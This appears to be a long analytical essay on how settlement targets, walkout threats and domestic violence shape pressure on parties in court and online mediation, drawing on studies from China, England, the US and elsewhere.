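It is hard to say how much of this the quotas caused. A Chinese judge who mediates a case normally goes on to decide it if the mediation fails, so any warning about the likely ruling comes from the person who will make it. Conlon and colleagues' students also pressed more when they had the power to decide the case. Chinese judges had other reasons to avoid a judgment. The losing side can appeal against a judgment but ordinarily not against a mediated agreement, and a litigant's complaint to higher authorities can damage a judge's record. Isolating the effect of quotas would require comparing courts that differed only in whether they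 had one.

How courts counted cases may have mattered as much as the level of the target. They commonly counted withdrawn cases toward it along with mediated ones. A settlement needs both parties, but a plaintiff can withdraw alone, so a judge who is short of the target near the end of the year can close a case by pressing only the plaintiff. The plaintiff may be the richer party, and may have a weak claim, but the withdrawal counts the same either way.

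### England's compulsory hour

English courts have experimented with pressing parties to attend mediation, which can lower the settlement rate. *Twisting arms* (2007), a Ministry of Justice evaluation led by the legal scholar Hazel Genn, examined one voluntary scheme and one that was close to compulsory, both at Central London County Court. In the voluntary scheme, the settlement rate had fallen from 62% in 1998 to below 40% in 2000 and again in 2003. Genn's team connected success with the parties' willingness to be there. Mediators they interviewed similarly thought the rate had declined because judges were pushing more people toward mediation, and more of them arrived with no wish to settle. Anyone who judged the mediators by their settlement rates in those years would have blamed them for the parties' unwillingness.

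England made mediation compulsory for many small claims in May 2024. Burness Paull's *Compulsory mediation* explains that the court pauses the claim and refers both sides to a free one-hour session. If one side doesn't attend and the case doesn't settle, the judge must consider a penalty. The sessions are held by telephone, and according to Legal Futures' *MoJ rules out any exemptions to small claims mediation plan*, the parties never speak to each other. The mediator does not report on how seriously they took part, so a party can join the call, refuse every offer and still comply.

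This protects the right to refuse quite well, for both stubborn and frightened parties. But one hour is a tight limit. In the earlier worked example, even three hours left the mediator almost no choice but to press the side that conceded faster. The official figures don't record which side conceded.

They do record how many cases settle. HMCTS (2026), the courts and tribunals service whose staff run the mediations, reports that 1,585 of 5,339 small claims mediations settled in July 2025, and 2,663 of 10,001 in July 2026. Settlements rose by two-thirds, while the settlement rate fell from 29.7% to 26.6%. Over the twelve months to July 2026 the rate was about 28%, well below the 35% in Sackman's answer for the scheme's first year or so.

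If mediators were successfully pressing harder to keep their figures up, we would expect the settlement rate to rise, but it has fallen. University of Strathclyde's *Mediation in Civil Cases* reports that settlement rates tend to start low when mediation reaches a new area, which makes a fall after two years more surprising. The most likely explanation is probably the one from Central London, that the courts are sending more people who don't want to settle. The range of cases has also changed since 2024. Mediators could therefore be pressing harder than before and still settling a smaller share of cases.

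The government has strong reasons to want a high settlement rate. Before the scheme began, its impact assessment assumed that between 15% and 55% of cases would settle. According to Sackman, this would free between 1,400 and 5,200 days of court time a year and save businesses between £25 million and £92 million. Each extra percentage point would therefore free about 95 court days a year. Sackman added that a formal evaluation would inform decisions on expanding the scheme. Officials under pressure to raise the rate could easily pass that pressure on to mediators, but nothing in the published figures shows that they have.

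### Pressure without a mediator

Many disputes over online purchases never reach a mediator. On eBay, a buyer whose parcel hasn't arrived first opens a request on the site, and the seller has a few days to reply with a refund, a replacement or proof of delivery. If they can't agree, the buyer can ask eBay to decide. Colin Rule, who used to run the system, has said that eBay handled about 60 million disputes a year and resolved around 90% of them without staff getting involved.

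The meaning of a figure like that depends on how the company counts people who stop replying. A buyer who gives up on a £6 phone case no longer has a dispute a month later, but has hardly been helped. As a better test, Rule looked at what customers did next. He found that people tended to use the site more after going through the process, even if they lost, except when the case had dragged on for weeks. Few courts could use that test, since hardly anyone wants to return to a debt court.

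Deadlines put pressure on whichever side loses by staying silent. On eBay this is usually the seller, because a seller who ignores a complaint can expect to pay a refund. In a debt case it is the borrower. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that, in places with data, more than 70% of debt lawsuits ended in a default judgment, which a court gives the collector when the borrower doesn't respond.

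Suppose a court moves its debt cases to a website. A lender claims $1,000 from each of 100 borrowers who each owe only $600. The site suggests $800, payable in instalments. A borrower can accept with one click, or dispute the claim by finding and uploading old bank statements. A borrower who does nothing for 14 days owes the full $1,000. Say 20 accept the $800, 70 never reply, and 10 dispute the claim. Of those 10, five settle at $600 and five go to a hearing.

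The site could report that 25% of the cases ended in agreement, or that 95% were resolved if it counted default judgments as resolutions. At least 90 of the 100 borrowers would owe more than they should, even though nobody had argued with them or warned them about a trial. The suggested figure splits the difference between a fair number and an inflated one, which is what Alfini's bashers did.

The court could reverse this pressure without changing the software much. If the claim lapsed unless the lender uploaded proof of the debt within 14 days, a careless lender would lose by staying silent. The pressure would then fall on lenders, who are usually the stronger party. So the people who write the rules for such a site decide in advance which side to press, and they don't need to know who is pliable.

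British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online tribunal that hears small claims and disputes between apartment owners. The parties can negotiate directly, then a human case manager helps them look for an agreement, and a human tribunal member decides whatever is left. A respondent who doesn't answer in time can lose by default, as in a court. If such a tribunal published one resolution rate covering agreements, defaults and decisions, that rate would approach 100% however the case managers behaved, and only the share of agreements could reflect their behavior.

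England adopted a gentler default in May 2021, when its online service for money claims began to book a mediation appointment unless someone opted out. Previously, both sides had to opt in. HMCTS tested the change on claims between £500 and £10,000 brought by people without lawyers. Someone who overlooked the message would get an appointment but could still refuse every offer.

### Is anyone paid for each settlement?

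None of the court programmes described here pays mediators for each settlement they reach. Under the main American code of conduct, mediators should not accept a fee that depends on the result.

Some online businesses have charged this way. Cybersettle, a website for insurance claims that opened in the late 1990s, charged fees to parties whose cases settled. Each side secretly entered the figures it would accept, and the software closed the case if the figures were close enough. Cybersettle had a strong interest in settlements, but its software only compared numbers, so it could not press a claimant by telling her that a jury would dislike her. Payment per settlement seems much less risky when the business cannot choose whom to press, though it could still set deadlines or widen the gap that counts as close enough.

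In 2023 the customer service company Intercom began charging businesses 99 cents for each enquiry that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. An enquiry could count as resolved if the customer said the answer had helped or left without asking for anything more. Intercom could therefore earn the same 99 cents whether a customer left satisfied or frustrated. Fin answers on behalf of one company and does not mediate, but a developer who trained an AI mediator with a reward for each agreement would also have to decide whether to count a party's silence as agreement.

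### In defence of the count

Courts can easily count settlements. The mediator records whether the case settled, and the lawyers and judge will soon notice a mistake. There is no similar check on whether she was fair. Asking the parties doesn't solve the problem, because a mediator who lowered a party's hopes during the mediation may get a better review for it.

Most people in a lawsuit also want it to end. In Ohio, 71% of parties who settled in mediation were satisfied with the experience, compared with 55% of all parties. Among those who settled, 51% were very satisfied with the outcome and 40% somewhat satisfied. A mediator who rarely gets an agreement is probably wasting people's time, and a court that didn't track settlements would take longer to find this out.

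The more serious objection is that a settlement rate doesn't show how many cases would have settled anyway. Some Ohio courts assigned cases to mediation at random, so Wissler could compare them with similar cases that weren't sent. Of the cases sent to mediation, 96% ended in a settlement or dismissal, compared with 94% of the others. The cases sent to mediation didn't end any sooner, either. In *Compulsory small claims mediation update*, Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026), English lawyers who have come round to the compulsory scheme, report that about a quarter of one team's mediated cases settled on the call. They accept that they can only guess what would have happened to those cases without mediation.

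Results elsewhere have been better. Resolution Systems Institute summarises an evaluation of California mediation pilots, which found that the share of cases going to trial fell by 24% to 30% in San Diego and Los Angeles. So mediation can spare people a trial, but a court can only tell whether it does by comparing mediated cases with similar unmediated ones. Courts rarely do this, since it means withholding mediation from some people who might want it.

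The count is easier to defend as a measure of a programme than of one mediator. Over thousands of cases, luck largely cancels out, and a sudden fall in the rate is worth investigating. If a court judges one mediator on 45 cases, it could easily mistake bad luck or a run of $25,000 claims for poor work. She also has more control over how hard she presses than over which cases she gets, so pressing harder is the obvious response to a bad year.

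Welsh wants courts to keep counting settlements, but also to ask the parties whether the process and the outcome were fair. Courts would also record how many cases came back because someone had not complied, the sums people agreed on, and the demographics of the parties and mediators. Her main worry is that some groups may consistently get worse settlements because of who they are, and that no one would know. Suppose tenants in one county who speak little English agree to pay $400 more than other tenants with the same arrears. If both groups settled 60% of the time, the court would not see the difference in its settlement rates, but would see it in the records of sums and demographics.

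They would not show whether a mediator's pressure had caused it, since the landlords might have made those tenants worse offers from the start. To find out, a court would also need each side's first serious offer and the order in which the two sides changed their positions, which mediators would be reluctant to hand over.

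## Giving ground to the party who threatens to leave

A mediator who wants a high settlement rate has to keep both parties talking until they sign. This gives some power to anyone who seems likely to walk out, and the other side may make the concessions. Eric Solotoff, a New Jersey divorce lawyer, raises the problem in *Settlement Anxiety* (2010), a post on the blog of his firm, Fox Rothschild. He asks whether a mediator who knows that one spouse will never settle on reasonable terms should press the reasonable one just to get a deal.

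Practitioners use the term "high-conflict party" for someone who persistently blames, threatens or refuses to compromise. The term describes behavior and is not a diagnosis. Most advice for mediators on handling such people recommends accommodating them in some ways but not in others.

### Eddy's method

Much of the advice comes from Bill Eddy, a lawyer, therapist and mediator who co-founded the High Conflict Institute, a training firm. He developed a four-step method in his family practice and explained it in *New Ways For Mediation* (2012). First, the mediator explains the process, tells the parties that she will not pressure them, and has them sign an agreement to mediate. Second, the parties write their own agenda. Third, they take turns proposing who will do what, and when. The party hearing a proposal asks questions before answering "yes," "no" or "I'll think about it," and anyone who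 says no has to make a new proposal. Finally, the agreement is written up, which often takes high-conflict people at least twice as long as others.

Throughout, the mediator makes what Eddy calls EAR statements, which show empathy, attention or respect. She might tell a father that she respects his commitment to his children. She keeps talk about the past short, because it tends to restart the blaming. Eddy's (2026) training slides, *Understanding and Managing High Conflict Disputes*, recommend describing at least three options if the parties get stuck, since a single option would sound like an instruction. In *10 Paradigm Shifts of High Conflict Mediation* (2017), he also suggests letting people think about a deal overnight, so that they can take credit for the decision instead of blaming the mediator.

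Eddy prefers to keep people in the same room if they will have to keep dealing with each other, but accepts that they may need to spend part of the mediation apart. Some evidence suggests that separating them helps. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, report on 51 hearings at a centre in western New York. In caucus, people were less openly hostile than in joint sessions, gave more information and proposed more new alternatives.

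None of this involves giving an aggressive person better terms. The slides warn mediators not to agree with what an upset person claims, and not to bend the rules under pressure. Eddy also tells mediators to let go of the outcome, because high-conflict people notice when someone is pushing them toward a settlement and turn against that person. He says, based on his own experience, that the less the mediator focused on the outcome, the more often it was positive and lasting.

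A mediator who follows only half of this advice could end up doing what the critics describe. If she learns that pushing high-conflict people backfires but still needs a settlement, she can only push the calm party.

### Better treatment or better terms?

Mediators can accommodate a difficult person by changing how they run the mediation, such as their tone, the seating or the pace, or by getting that person a better deal. Rogers mostly discusses the first kind of accommodation in *How to Mediate with Difficult People*, written for the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution in London. He advises giving both sides rooms that are as equal as possible, telling the difficult side's story back to them, and being patient.

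Changing how a demand is presented can sometimes save a negotiation. Civil Rights Mediation's *Did a party ever threaten to walk out of a mediation?* collects interviews with mediators from the Community Relations Service, a US Justice Department agency that deals with racial and ethnic conflict. One of them, Stephen Thom, handled a dispute over Native American remains that a university wanted to keep for two more months. The tribal representatives felt that agreeing would betray their ancestors. After hours of deadlock, one representative privately told the mediators that the university should simply announce that the remains were unavailable. The university was reluctant to sound so dogmatic, but doing so broke the deadlock. It kept the remains for the two months without the tribes having to give permission.

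In another of Thom's cases, a town council told the mediators in confidence that it was willing to let its police chief go. The mediators kept asking the tribe on the other side what would make a difference until it suggested new police leadership. The council then agreed, and the tribe could claim the change as a win.

But a change in the mediator's manner can also affect the terms of the settlement. Eddy's limits on discussing the past could keep a mother like Grillo's Linda from making her best argument for custody. Patience can also raise the calmer party's bill if the mediator charges both sides by the hour.

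Offering options can have a similar effect. Suppose a mother asks to have the children for half the weekends, and the father demands every weekend. The mediator says other families have given the father half, two-thirds or three-quarters. The mediator has been polite to both parents and has imposed nothing, but the best option on the list for the mother is now her opening request.

The mediator may also misjudge who is being difficult. Colorado Lawyer's *Managing High-Conflict Dissolutions in Mediation and Court* (2022) distinguishes the "initiator" of a conflict from the "target." An initiator may know how to provoke a spouse into an outburst, which can turn the mediator against the real victim. The Association for Conflict Resolution's *Guidance for Physically Safe Conflict Resolution* (2025) warns that such behaviour can lead to coerced outcomes if mediators don't check it. It adds that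 mediators show bias if they let one person's behaviour pass but step in when another does the same, so they should plan their responses in advance.

### When to believe a threat to walk out

A threat to leave is credible if the person would do better by leaving than by accepting the current offer. Korobkin's first Goliath would accept as little as $50,000 to avoid a trial. If he threatens to leave over a final offer of $45,000, he probably means it, but at $60,000 he is probably bluffing, because leaving would cost him $10,000.

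A mediator can test a party's threat to leave by asking him privately when the trial would be, what it would cost and what would happen if he lost. *Private meetings with the mediator*, from the Hong Kong legal information service CLIC, describes comparing an offer with the best and worst outcomes that could follow if the talks fail. If the offer still looks worse than his realistic alternative, he has a good reason to leave.

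The other side can also test the threat. Attorney at Law Magazine's *9 Tips for Dealing With the Bully in Mediation* advises a bullied party to say, through the mediator, that it came to settle and will make a reasonable offer. If the reply is useless, that party can leave but stay open to talking later.

Limits that a party calls final are often flexible. In Advocate Magazine's *Don't walk out*, the employment lawyer Bernard Alexander describes a common pattern. The defendant opens at $5,000, reaches $20,000 hours later, and says it has almost no authority to go higher. The mediator replies that the plaintiff wants at least six figures, so the mediation is probably over. After a private discussion, the defence asks the mediator to propose a figure in the plaintiff's range. If both sides want a proposal like this, Alexander says, the case will probably settle for far more than the defence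 said it could pay.

Some parties do leave. In *Games People Play in Mediation*, published in Attorney at Law Magazine, mediator Amy Lieberman recalls a case in which more than a dozen plaintiffs had taken the day off work, but the company's lawyer was gone by 1 p.m. He told her by phone that he had never intended to settle that day and "just came to put our number down." The case took another year to resolve. Lieberman thinks packing up to leave sometimes shows the other side you are serious, but it can also mean you never find out how much more they would have paid.

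A threat is harder to test when the person making it is too angry to think it through. According to Eddy, high-conflict people often fail to connect their actions with realistic consequences. An angry Goliath might walk away from $60,000 and regret it the next day. If he has a reputation for doing this, his threats are more credible, because the mediator cannot assume he will act in his own interest.

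The threat also puts pressure on the mediator. Advocate Magazine's *Mediation impasse* observes that threatening an impasse works especially well when one party needs a deal more than the other, and that commercial mediators are hired to settle cases. Trueman reports that some mediators may not stand up to lawyers who try to control the process, because they fear losing future work. Others find it easier to let parties leave, and one told him, "You can't want a settlement more than the parties do."

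Mediators in the Civil Rights Mediation interviews responded to walkouts in several ways. Angel Alderete asked a group in Fresno why they were leaving, then let them go. Efrain Martinez brought back a school superintendent, parents and a civil rights group by having each side listen to the other for 15 minutes. When black police officers threatened to leave, Ozell Sutton blocked the door and assured them that he would pursue their interests. This was more than a difference in style, because he promised one side his support while the white officers waited in another room.

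### What a party learns when leaving pays

Suppose a builder and a property company expect to mediate four disputed bills, one after another. In each case, after legal fees, going to court would leave the builder with $40,000 and cost the company $60,000. They would normally settle at $50,000. In the first mediation, the builder packs his bag to leave when the company offers $50,000, and the worried mediator persuades the company to add $4,000. The builder does the same in the other three mediations.

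Now suppose the company could have stopped the later threats by refusing the first one. Its total cost would depend on whether the builder really left:

| What happens in the first dispute | Cost of first dispute | Cost of next three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company gives in | $54,000 | $162,000 | $216,000 |
| It refuses and the builder stays | $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| It refuses and the builder leaves | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |

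If there were only one dispute, the company should give in whenever it thought the builder was more than 40% likely to leave. With four disputes, it should refuse even if it is certain that he will leave. But the mediator may be handling only the first dispute. She gets a settlement if the company gives in and might be left with an impasse if it refuses, and she loses nothing from the later threats.

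The builder also takes a risk by threatening to leave. He gains $4,000 if the threat works but loses $10,000 if it fails and he has to go to court, so the threat is worth making only if it works more than about 71% of the time. But if the mediator runs after him and brings him back to the same $50,000, a failed threat costs him nothing, so he might as well try it every time.

The company will probably adapt as well. It might stop at $46,000 and save the last $4,000 for when the builder threatens to leave. He would then have to make a threat just to get the old price.

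A single refusal may not change someone's behaviour. In *Mediation for Bullies?* (2010), Eddy argues that workplace bullying thrives where organisations reward it, and that some bullies will change when they face clear consequences but others cannot. An article in *Colorado Lawyer* suggests that initiators who don't get what they expected may become less willing to pay for a long fight. Neither article measures these effects.

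Some people seem to bargain with future cases in mind. A lawyer writing in Plaintiff Magazine (2019) thinks insurers use mediation to test whether plaintiffs will say no. One of the defence lawyers Trueman interviewed described an insurance adjuster who plans each mediation, ignores threats from the plaintiff's lawyer, and gets terrific results.

Still, a mediator should not refuse a demand just because it comes with a threat. Dick Salem, another of the Civil Rights Mediation interviewees, was mediating in a prison when lawyers helping the inmates said they would stop coming unless staff stopped harassing them. They received assurances and the issue was resolved. If the harassment was real, they were entitled to those assurances without threatening to leave.

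### Leaning on the reasonable side

Solotoff raised his question after a mediator who was assessing his client's case said he was creating "settlement anxiety." Solotoff took this to mean making the client nervous enough to compromise. He does not object to a mediator pointing out real weaknesses. If fair alimony is anywhere from $100,000 to $125,000 a year and the spouses are at opposite ends of that range, the mediator can reasonably press both toward the middle. He objects when one spouse's position is absurd and the mediator tells the other spouse that their good case is weak. He does not say that this happened to his client.

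A plaintiffs' lawyer makes a more specific complaint in Oginski Law's *Bad Negotiating Tactic During Mediation*. The mediator asked him for a lower demand before finding out whether the defence would offer anything, and said she always began this way. He was ready to walk out. Unlike the injured man in the car accident case, he would presumably say his opening demand was reasonable.

Defendants have similar stories. In Advocate Magazine's *The room where it happens*, a defendant's representative recalls giving way with a red-faced judge standing over them while the plaintiff sobbed. The concession cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the representative had to explain the decision back at the office. In this case, the pliable party was the one with the money. Some insurance staff told Trueman that they suspected bias when a mediator's comments were consistently "pro-plaintiff."

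Mediators themselves are less likely to describe pressing the reasonable side, though some are candid about their incentives. In Wolters Kluwer's *Wanting It Too Much*, a mediator wonders whether to declare an "artificial impasse" with uncooperative lawyers while not intending to let them leave. An article from the mediation company JAMS (2025) advises that where ethical guidelines don't settle what to do, "the goal of advancing settlement should serve as the mediator's compass." If one spouse is immovable and the other flexible, following that advice would usually mean pressing the flexible one.

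Other mediators aim their pressure at the unreasonable side. Forman (2015), a family lawyer, gives the example of telling a parent who demands every Thanksgiving with the children that no judge will award it. When one side isn't making a serious offer, Thom sometimes tells that side in caucus that the others "gave up a lot more than you gave up."

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and much of it comes from lawyers with a grievance. Nobody seems to have counted how often mediators press the more reasonable party, and the people who complain about it are usually judging their own reasonableness.

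### Paying for peace

The calmer party may knowingly choose to give up more. Despite his objections, Solotoff accepts in the 2014 version of *Settlement Anxiety* that it "is their choice" if people take a worse deal to finish a case and move on with their lives.

Giving ground to the party who threatens to leave can be sensible. Suppose a husband refuses to pay more than $90,000 a year in alimony for three years. His wife would probably win $110,000 a year at trial, but the trial would cost her $50,000. She would gain $60,000 in alimony and be only $10,000 better off, after perhaps another year of fighting and with some risk of losing. Many people would rather settle. A mediator who urged her to hold out for a fair figure would be asking her to take on that expense, delay and risk for the sake of the mediator's principles.

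But the wife can make that choice only if the mediator is honest with her. If the mediator says, "I don't think he'll move, and a trial would cost you $50,000," she knows that settling means giving up money for peace. If the mediator instead tells her, falsely, that a court would never award more than $90,000, she might sign the same agreement without realising she had given up anything.

She should also consider whether the couple will have to negotiate again. A couple without children may need to settle only once, but the parents of a four-year-old could be negotiating for another fourteen years. A husband who has saved $20,000 a year by refusing to compromise has little reason to be more flexible about the summer holidays.

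## Mediation when one party fears the other

A wife may have good reason to accept less alimony if she only wants to avoid a trial. But suppose her husband used to hit her. They are dividing $120,000 of savings, and a court would probably give her half. A trial would cost her $10,000, so on money alone she would settle for $50,000 or more. However, he has told her she will be sorry if she takes him to court, and she would give up another $30,000 to avoid what he might do, so she will now accept $20,000.

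The husband offers $25,000 and his wife agrees within ten minutes. An observer counting the mediator's attempts to press her would find none, because the mediator has not criticised her case or warned her about anything. The pressure came from her husband at home, possibly years earlier.

The right to refuse a settlement is little use to someone who is afraid of what will happen if she does, yet defenders of settlement-minded mediation rely on that right. If the mediator asks her in front of the person she fears why she is accepting so little, she cannot safely answer.

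Intimate partner violence is physical or sexual violence by a current or former partner. Many researchers also include coercive control, which is running someone's daily life through threats, surveillance or control of money. Such cases are common in family mediation. In *Mediating when domestic violence is a factor*, Pearson (1997) estimated that violence played a part in at least half the cases in American court-based divorce mediation programmes. The programmes excluded only about 5% of cases because of concerns about safety or unequal power.

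Fear can also make a parent less willing to compromise. A mother who thinks the father will hurt the children may repeatedly refuse the mediator's suggestion of overnight visits. If the mediator doesn't know her reasons, or doesn't believe them, she looks like the high-conflict party and he looks reasonable. The same woman could therefore concede too easily on money and then be pressed hard over the children.

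### When someone mentions violence

Greatbatch and Dingwall, who wrote about Paul and Hazel's two houses, later analysed what was said in family mediation sessions when someone brought up violence. In *The Marginalization of Domestic Violence in Divorce Mediation* (1999), they found that mediators treated violence as a side issue, but they traced this to how victims raised it. Victims spoke indirectly and tentatively, so a listener could conclude that the violence was minor or that the victim was not making a serious accusation. The victims may have been testing whether it was safe to say more.

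For example, a woman might say that her husband "got a bit physical" once or twice. If the mediator responds by asking who will collect the children on Saturday, the woman will probably not mention it again, and the mediator may never realise that the question cut off a disclosure.

*So presumably things have moved on since then?* (Trinder, Firth and Jenks, 2010) is a study of 15 sessions in English courts in which conciliators tried to settle disputes over contact with children. The researchers used conversation analysis, which examines how each remark responds to the one before. The conciliators routinely ignored, reframed or rejected allegations of harm, often even clear ones, unless evidence from outside the session already supported them. How they did so depended partly on how specific and persistent the parent was. A conciliator who asks a question like the one in the paper's title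 treats the violence as over and invites the parent to agree.

Trinder and colleagues suggest that the conciliators saw their job as getting settlements, arranging contact and moving cases along, seemingly at the expense of managing risk. This partly supports the charge against settlement-driven mediators. But the conciliators also favoured a particular outcome, contact with both parents, so their approach resembles selective facilitation as much as a push for any settlement.

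The conciliators were in a difficult position because they could not hold a trial, and a father who denied the allegation would have objected if they had treated it as proven. But ignoring an unproven allegation isn't neutral either, because the parents then negotiate as though it were false.

Mediators can also weaken a complaint about violence even while acknowledging the violence. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb analysed 30 community mediation sessions and described how talk about violence shifted from rights to needs. Someone who starts by saying that a neighbour had no right to hit him might end up discussing his need for better communication. The neighbour has needs too, so the two can now bargain over something that was not originally negotiable.

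For *In the Name of Harmony*, He and Ng observed court trials in China and interviewed judges at length. They found that judges often passed over a husband's violence in mediation, even when they could establish that it had happened, because mentioning it again would have invited him to deny it and put the deal at risk. China's quotas may have contributed, but any mediator who needs both parties to sign could do the same.

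A court's priorities seem to greatly affect how it handles domestic violence. *Threat to Family Stability or Social Stability?* (He, 2025) compared how two Chinese courts handled protection orders, which tell an abuser to stop or stay away. Judges in a prosperous coastal city saw violence as a threat to social order and helped women bring claims. Judges in a rural court were more worried about family stability and took the opposite approach.

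### What mediators recommended for the children

In some California counties, a mediator who cannot get an agreement may recommend a custody arrangement to the judge. Her report goes into the court file, which gives researchers an unusual chance to read her assessment of the case. *Mandatory Custody Mediation* (Saccuzzo, Johnson and Koen, 2003) compared 200 failed mediations that had signs of domestic violence with 200 that had none, all from cases filed in San Diego in 1996. The mediations lasted two and a half hours on average.

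In 123 of the cases, a screening form completed for the court contained a current allegation of domestic violence. In 70 of these (57%), the mediators failed to address the allegation in their reports. In another 37 cases, however, they found violence that did not appear on any form or in the file. In most of those, the accused parent or a lawyer had filled in the form and denied the violence.

Seeing the parents together may have made violence easier to miss. In 70 cases, the form recorded both an allegation of violence and a temporary restraining order. The mediator had seen the parents together in 75% of the cases where her report left out the violence, compared with 53% of those where she discussed it.

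Mediators' recommendations were much the same with or without violence. When parents disputed legal custody (the right to make major decisions about a child), mediators recommended sharing it in 91% of the violent cases and 90% of the others. The researchers calculated that, under the recommendations, mothers would have had the children more than three-quarters of the time in 35% of the violent cases and 40% of the others.

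The published version, Johnson, Saccuzzo and Koen's *Child Custody Mediation in Cases of Domestic Violence* (2005), concluded that mediation was failing to protect victims. The evidence that mediators overlooked serious allegations is strong. But the study cannot show whether mediators press frightened parents into agreements, because it included only mediations that ended without one. It also had no comparison group of violent cases that went straight to a judge.

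Some mediators told the researchers that they didn't address allegations because they didn't believe them. They often suspected that the allegations were a tactic to win custody. In one case, the father had threatened to slit the mother's throat in front of their two small children, and a court had convicted him of making a terrorist threat. The mediator still wrote that she could not establish whether the mother's account was true, and thought the mother was trying to reduce the father's time with the children.

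According to the *NIJ Journal*, published by the US Justice Department's research institute, mothers' lawyers often advised them not to tell the mediator about abuse, and women who did tell often fared worse. Those women may have had harder cases to begin with. If this advice is common, even a mediator willing to act on the violence may not hear about it.

*Safety Concerns and Conciliation Experiences Among Women Divorcing Controlling or Abusive Husbands* (Rivera, 2010) reports how 19 mothers in Michigan described their meetings with court conciliators, who also recommended custody arrangements. Thirteen had told the conciliator about the abuse or controlling behaviour. Thirteen felt that the conciliator judged, blamed, disbelieved or dismissed them. Fifteen had a negative experience overall, including some who got the custody arrangement they wanted.

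Rivera found that conciliators rarely took the abuse into account. The father's belligerence during the meeting made more difference, and in several cases it helped the mother. Similarly, New York's community mediators criticised people with an aggressive manner. A father who frightens his wife at home but stays calm in front of the conciliator therefore has an advantage over one who shouts.

Nineteen mothers' recollections cannot show how common this is, and Rivera did not have the fathers' or conciliators' accounts. But she found that seven of the women lost trust in the system and were less inclined to go back to court over custody, even if a child was at risk. This would be hard to learn from court records, where such cases would look closed.

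### How screening works and what it misses

Screening means trying to find out, ideally before the parties meet, whether one of them has suffered abuse or is afraid. It works best if someone asks each person alone about particular acts. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of couples starting marital therapy in which only 6% of wives mentioned violence when they listed their main marital problems. When an interviewer asked each spouse separately about physical abuse, 44% of wives reported it, and 53% did so on a questionnaire that listed specific acts.

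Many programmes have fallen short of this. In a 1995 survey of 149 mediation programmes, also cited by Ballard and colleagues, 80% reported some form of screening, but only half said they screened each party separately and asked directly about violent behaviour.

Ballard and colleagues then tested how much partner violence careful screening was missing. They recruited 61 pairs of parents at two linked mediation clinics in southern Indiana. The mediators, many of them law students, checked court and criminal records, asked about past conflict and nearly always spoke to each parent alone. They had training on partner violence every semester. In 30 randomly chosen cases, the parents also completed a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether the other parent had pushed, choked or followed them, or demanded obedience, in the past year. The mediators didn't see the answers.

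After each case, the mediators said whether they thought there had been violence. They missed about half of the cases in which a parent had reported it on the questionnaire. When two mediators handled a case together, they did not always agree.

Mediators were more likely to notice violence when a father had used many different kinds of it, but a score for how severe and frequent the violence was did not predict whether they noticed. Their failure to notice therefore does not seem to be explained by reasonable decisions not to call a case violent over a single shove. These details are uncertain because there were only 30 questionnaire cases, but the overall failure rate is worrying for a clinic that took the problem seriously.

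A questionnaire can also identify violence without measuring how pliable it has made someone. A woman whose husband hit her once, years ago, may now bargain with him confidently. Another woman's husband may control her bank account and threaten to take the children without ever having touched her. Some commentators have therefore argued that the decision to mediate should depend on how intimidated a person is at the time. That test seems more relevant, but fear is harder to check than a criminal record, and it can change after the screening, for instance if a husband follows his wife to her car between sessions.

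### Keeping the parents apart

The best evidence on adapted mediation comes from Washington, DC, where the court's mediation division used to send cases with serious partner violence back to a judge. *New Services for Families in the DC Superior Court* (Applegate, Adams and colleagues, 2019) describes how the division's staff began to question this policy and tested two alternatives with researchers. Staff interview each parent separately, using a structured set of questions called the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns. The parents arrive and leave at different times, and staff escort them to separate suites. The mediation never deals with whether the abuse happened.

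In shuttle mediation, the parents sit in separate rooms and the mediator walks between them, so the parents never see or speak to each other. In video mediation, the parents and the mediator each sit in a separate room and talk on screen, and the mediator can also speak to either parent alone.

In *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 64 cases to shuttle mediation, 65 to video mediation and 67 to ordinary litigation. All involved violence that staff considered too serious for a joint session. *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence* (Shack, 2021), a summary of the results, reports that parents in either kind of mediation felt safer and less afraid than parents in litigation. They were also more satisfied with the process, but no more satisfied with the outcome. Litigated cases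 took three times as long to finish.

Shuttle mediation produced agreements in 43% of cases, and video mediation in 22%. Mediators also preferred shuttle mediation. They thought it was appropriate in 90% of the cases that used it, compared with 78% for video.

A court concerned only with its settlement rate would choose shuttle mediation, which in this trial was probably better for the parents too. Some parents who used it told staff that they liked having time to think about a proposal without interruption. In Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues' follow-up a year later, *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution* (2021), parents who had mediated by video reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than those who had used shuttle. But shuttle mediation consists entirely of caucuses, and the published results do not measure how hard the mediators pressed the parents.

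The researchers found no significant differences in custody or parenting time between the mediated and litigated cases. This is only limited reassurance that mediation didn't lead victims to give up more than they would have lost before a judge, because only about a third of the mediated cases ended in a mediated agreement. If those agreements were worse for victims, the other two-thirds of cases could easily have hidden the difference.

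After a year, the difference in satisfaction had disappeared. The three groups also did not differ significantly in continuing violence, children's wellbeing or how often they went back to court.

The trial left out many of the most dangerous cases. Staff excluded families with an open child abuse case or an immediate danger that needed emergency action. They also excluded parents who were in prison, had a pending criminal case that would interfere, were too ill to take part or lived too far away. They left out same-sex couples because there were too few to study. Both parents had to agree to join, knowing that they had a two-in-three chance of mediation. The building had guards, a metal detector and panic buttons. Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues say that their results do not support compulsory mediation in such cases and do not apply to mediation with both parents in the same room.

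### Exclude these cases or adapt to them?

The Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's 2011 treaty on violence against women, requires governments to prohibit compulsory mediation and conciliation in cases of violence the treaty covers. It does not ban mediation that a victim freely chooses. England normally expects separating parents to attend a meeting about mediation before they apply to court, but exempts people with certain kinds of evidence of domestic abuse. Someone who has never told the police or a doctor about the abuse may find this exemption hard to use.

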